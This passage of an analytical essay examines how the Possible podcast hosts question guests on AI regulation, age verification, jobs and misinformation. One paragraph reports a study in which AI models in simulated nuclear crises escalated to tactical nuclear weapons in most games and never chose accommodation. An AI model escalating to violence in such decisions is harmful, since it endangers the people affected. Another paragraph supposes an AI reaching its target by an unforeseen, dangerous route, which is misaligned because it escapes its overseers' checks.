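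This is a good follow-up because a company cannot apply Raskin's special limits for children unless it knows which users are children. Finger had evidently thought about the subject before. Possible's *Reid riffs on AI companions, human friends, and age gates* (2025), a Reid Riffs episode from 28 May, had covered Zuckerberg's suggestion that AI could serve as a friend to lonely people, along with the risks to children.

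Hoffman said checking users' ages was "relatively easy" if perfection was not required. He said some bright child with a parent's driving licence would always get through, but 98% "and maybe more" was achievable. He gave no source for the figure, and it is unclear what it measures. If a service has 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18, and correctly classifies 98% of each group, it would let 200,000 minors through and wrongly restrict 1.8 million adults, who would then have to prove their age. If he meant 98% of all users, the figure could be almost worthless, because a system that approved everyone would be 98% accurate on a service where 2% of users are minors.

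The errors would also cluster around the age of 18, because telling a boy of 17 from one of 18 is much harder than telling a nine-year-old from a forty-year-old. Older teenagers are also among the most likely to want a companion chatbot or erotica. A regulator would therefore need separate figures for children who get through and adults who are turned away, preferably by age. Hoffman was right that a rule can be useful without being perfect, as with the sale of alcohol, but his 98% is still an assertion, which Finger accepted with the reply "Interesting".

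Raskin agreed with Hoffman and proposed checking users' ages on the device. If Apple stored a user's age securely on the phone, a social media company could check with the phone that the user was old enough and learn little else. This would protect privacy better than uploading identity documents to every site, but Apple would still need to establish the user's age and deal with children who borrow or inherit an adult's phone. Finger said "Fair enough" and returned to Hoffman for his regulations. She had drawn out a workable design that neither man had mentioned before, though nobody questioned the claim that it would be easy.

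### What Reid Riffs add on regulation

Finger has repeatedly asked Hoffman about regulation. In Possible's *Reid riffs on AI regulation* (2024), released on 14 August, she asked him where the United States fits into global regulation and how it could learn from where early rules on social media "fell short". Her question assumes that too little regulation can do damage, which a technology investor would not necessarily emphasize. They returned to the subject the following February in Possible's *Reid riffs on the AI race with China* (2025), which covered the potential benefits of an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell in the United States, so an equivalent for AI could mean government approval before release, a much stronger measure than disclosure.

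By 12 November 2025, the discussion on Possible had moved from whether to regulate AI to what states were already doing. *How we regulate AI could decide the next century* (2025), released a week before the Raskin interview, covered laws in Utah, California and Illinois, including chatbot disclosure rules and bans on AI therapy. According to the show notes, Hoffman explained the logic behind these policies, so regular listeners may already have heard some of the case for the Illinois law. The episode also covered OpenAI's own limits on medical, legal and financial advice, and why safe harbor laws "could unlock life-saving potential".

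A safe harbor law shields companies from liability if they meet stated conditions, so its effects depend almost entirely on those conditions. A state might protect the maker of a medical chatbot only if it had published test results, reported serious errors and directed emergencies to a doctor. Such a law could combine Hoffman's two wishes, since a company would have to give audited answers to be protected. If the conditions were weak, injured patients would have nobody to sue. The show notes mention the benefits of safe harbor laws but no objections to them, though Finger may have raised some.

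Finger's own words are available in a machine transcript of Possible's *The AI Kept Choosing War* (2026), the episode of 11 March 2026. The transcript labels the speakers only A and B, but A opens by greeting "Reid", so A is Finger. She began by describing a King's College London study in which AI models played out 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and never chose to surrender or accommodate the other side. She asked what this meant for conflict between nations, and later whether the models were at fault or reflected a human doctrine of deterrence that had been more aggressive than people thought. Hoffman answered the second question by saying that the models had learned from strategic writing without the fear and mercy that restrain people.

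Finger was much less probing about Anthropic. Hoffman, whose venture capital firm had invested in the company, defended it in its dispute with the Pentagon. He said it had refused mass surveillance of American citizens and autonomous decisions to kill, and that the second refusal reflected an expert's judgement that the technology was not ready. Finger said that chief executives usually boast about their products, and that when one says the technology isn't ready, "we should probably trust them".

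This makes some sense, because a company is more believable when it admits something that loses it business than when it boasts. But it applies only to the refusal on weapons. By Hoffman's account, Anthropic rejected mass surveillance on grounds of liberty, and would presumably have done so even if the technology had worked perfectly. The Pentagon's supporters could also fairly ask why a supplier should decide what an elected government does with a product it buys. Hoffman had partly answered this by saying that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, was not elected, but Anthropic's management was not elected either. Finger did not put the Pentagon's case to him and moved on to Condoleezza Rice and the value of personal relationships in diplomacy.

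## Company heads and scholars on safety, jobs, misuse and misinformation

An AI developer is a harder test of Finger's questioning than a critic such as Raskin. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and now runs it as Google DeepMind, joined Hoffman and Finger for a 57-minute episode on 9 April 2025.

### Hassabis on games, data and medicine

Possible's show notes, *Demis Hassabis on AI, game theory, multimodality, and the nature of creativity* (2025), divide the conversation into timed topics. Games took up 21 minutes. The three discussed the difference between "brute force" programs, which search through huge numbers of moves, and systems that learn a game for themselves. They spent several minutes on Move 37, a famous move by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and then turned to the video game StarCraft. Later topics included synthetic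 data (training material that computers generate), whether a model should answer quickly or take longer to give a better answer, and multimodal AI, which handles text, sound and images together.

None of the 13 topics is safety, regulation, jobs or misuse. The list covers the episode without gaps, so a discussion of several minutes on any of these would probably have had its own heading. A single question could easily have gone unlisted, though, and the notes don't show which host asked what. Castbox's machine-made summary (2025) of the episode's rerun on another podcast, *Pivot*, doesn't mention safety or regulation either, but it is short enough to have missed a brief exchange.

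The episode came closest to discussing governance in a five-minute exchange about where AI is developed. According to the digest, Hassabis wanted several centres of AI development around the world, so that the technology would not reflect the values of one small region such as Silicon Valley. DeepMind began in London but belongs to a Californian company, so an obvious follow-up question was how much say people in London have when they disagree with the parent company.

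The hosts could also have raised safety while discussing games. Move 37 delighted people because AlphaGo had found a strategy that its programmers didn't know. The worst result of an unexpected strategy in Go is a lost game, but if an AI system managing a company's computers found an equally unexpected way to reach its target, the staff might not recognise the danger until afterwards. The hosts could have asked Hassabis, "How would you check a Move 37 before letting it happen?" That question would have suited an optimistic show and given him a reason to describe a method.

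Finger always closes by asking about the next 15 years, so she very probably asked Hassabis too. According to the digest, he hopes AI will help to solve all diseases in that time and make today's medicine look medieval. That is an enormous claim to make in the last minutes of an interview. The second half of her standard question asks for a concrete first step, but there is no time left to test the answer.

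### What Hassabis said about regulation at Stanford

Hassabis spoke much more about risk in a conversation with Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) published in June. When Levin told him that American surveys showed a very negative view of AI, Hassabis replied that the public was right to be concerned. He expected AI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. He also blamed some of his peers for being "way too certain" in their predictions, and suspected that they had ulterior motives for some of their messages, such as raising money.

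Levin then reminded him that he had long wanted leading AI companies to regulate themselves, and asked whether he still wanted that now that they were competing at such high speed, or whether government should step in.

Hassabis said that, ideally, scientists would have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory. AGI might have taken ten years longer, but in the meantime people could have benefited from specialised systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Chatbots ended that hope by turning AI into a product that companies could improve with engineering and money.

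He described the result as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two companies each have a model that needs three more months of testing. Each has a reason to release early, either to get ahead of a rival that waits or to avoid falling further behind one that doesn't. Both therefore release early, although both would have preferred that everybody finish the tests. Hassabis called this a "race to the bottom" and said changing it was urgent.

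He proposed "smart regulation", which would involve government and adapt quickly. He thought ordinary rules were too slow, since anything designed two years earlier would already be "ancient history". He admitted that leading scientists would not agree on even a short list of necessary checks.

Hassabis answered frankly but did not propose a penalty. This is a serious omission, because a rule can end a prisoners' dilemma only if a company loses more than it gains by breaking it. He wanted the leading labs to inform the rules because they see the newest developments first. Their knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but he had just explained why competition rewards the lab that takes less care, so somebody outside the labs would have to decide when their advice was self-serving.

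Levin did not challenge any of this. He agreed the subject was complicated, mentioned the need to protect scientific breakthroughs, and said he looked forward to the plan Hassabis expected to discuss later in the year. He could have asked which safety test Google would accept tomorrow if its rivals accepted it too. Judged by follow-up questions, Levin was no tougher on Hassabis than Finger was on Raskin, and he got more out of Hassabis on regulation simply because he asked about it.

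The comparison is a little unfair to *Possible*, because the Stanford interview came more than a year later, when public hostility to AI was a natural subject for a university president. But Hassabis told Levin that he had been very worried about a race 10 and 15 years earlier, so he would presumably have had plenty to say about one in April 2025. He also told the Stanford audience that the industry should "stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer" and actually cure it. The same complaint applies to the *Possible* interview, which ends with a hope of solving all diseases.

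### How much time other guests spent on social questions

Other guest episodes of *Possible* spent more time on these subjects. The table uses timed notes from Hoffman's feed for the episode with Amjad Masad of Replit, and from Possible for *Latanya Sweeney on AI, trust, and privacy* (2025) and the historian Yuval Noah Harari's June 2025 appearance. Times are rounded to the nearest half minute.

| Guest | Topic | Minutes |
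|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Where in the world people develop AI | 5 |
| Masad | Fear, scepticism and cultural responsibility | 5.5 |
| Masad | Jobs and adapting to AI | 17 |
| Sweeney | Trust in AI, including a chatbot's proposals | 6.5 |
| Sweeney | Content moderation | 6.5 |
| Harari | How societies can correct their own errors | 6.5 |
| Harari | What political leaders need to do | 2.5 |

These figures measure how much time each topic got, not how hard the hosts pressed, since a 17-minute discussion of jobs can consist entirely of reassurance. They do suggest that the show's optimistic premise doesn't keep social questions out and that its hosts don't save them for scholars. Jobs were the longest topic in the interview with Masad, who is an awkward person to ask about them because his company sells software that lets people build programs without writing code.

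### Jobs

Reed Hastings of Netflix was another guest with a direct interest in AI, because he sits on the board of Anthropic. The notes for his April 2026 episode on Hoffman's feed include the question of whether the disruption facing workers is "a wages problem, a jobs problem, or something else entirely." The question isn't credited to either host.

According to a summary of the episode, Possible's *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings* (2026), Hastings expected AI to affect logical, symbolic and administrative work most. He thought teaching, entertainment, the trades and leadership would last for decades because they depend on human feeling. In the same week, *Reed Hastings says AI will drive a return to humanities* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted his advice: "I'd be doubling down on emotional skills".

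Teachers and electricians may not be safe even if Hastings is right about what AI can do. If large numbers of office workers lose their jobs and retrain for the occupations he considers durable, they will compete with the people already in them, and pay could fall even in jobs that AI has not automated. A useful follow-up question would have been how many displaced administrators the schools could hire, and who would pay them.

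Finger has also discussed layoffs with Hoffman on Reid Riffs, and his position seems to have changed. On 11 February 2026, according to the notes on Hoffman's feed, he argued that people were wrongly blaming AI for layoffs caused by economic turbulence and companies reorganising after the pandemic. On 13 May he described layoffs at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare as signs of a shift towards "AI-native organizations".

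Hoffman may not have contradicted himself. These could have been different kinds of layoff, and a company can reorganise around AI before AI can do the work of the people it dismisses. But an employee who has just lost a job would want to know which it was. Finger took part in both episodes, so she was well placed to ask him what had changed in three months and what evidence would separate the two explanations, such as whether the companies later rehired for the same roles.

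### Trust, misinformation and misuse

The episode with Sweeney, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, included more than three minutes of feedback on LinkedIn, Hoffman's former company. Harari and the hosts agreed that people need trustworthy AI that seeks the truth, but they disagreed about how achievable it is. In June 2026, Kanjun Qiu, who runs the AI lab Imbue, discussed how to build agents that are "systemically trustworthy, not just convincingly so".

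The week after Harari's appearance, Finger and Hoffman returned to who is responsible for keeping AI in line with human values. According to the notes to Possible's *Reid riffs on if AI can become conscious* (2025), about six and a half minutes of the 18-minute episode covered the role of AI labs and their accountability. Hassabis, who had been on the show two months earlier, would have been a better person to ask because he could have committed his own lab to something, while Hoffman could only give an investor's opinion of what labs should do.

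In the 29 April 2026 episode of Reid Riffs, Hoffman accepted that misinformation and isolation were real risks, but argued that the outcome depends on how actively people steer the technology. Three weeks earlier on the show, he and Finger had discussed how AI was making security breaches more frequent and exposing weaknesses deep inside software faster than traditional defences could cope. It is hard to object to steering until it costs someone money, as it could if an AI company delayed a model to give other firms time to repair the security flaws it can find. Hoffman's investments would make his answer to that proposal worth hearing.
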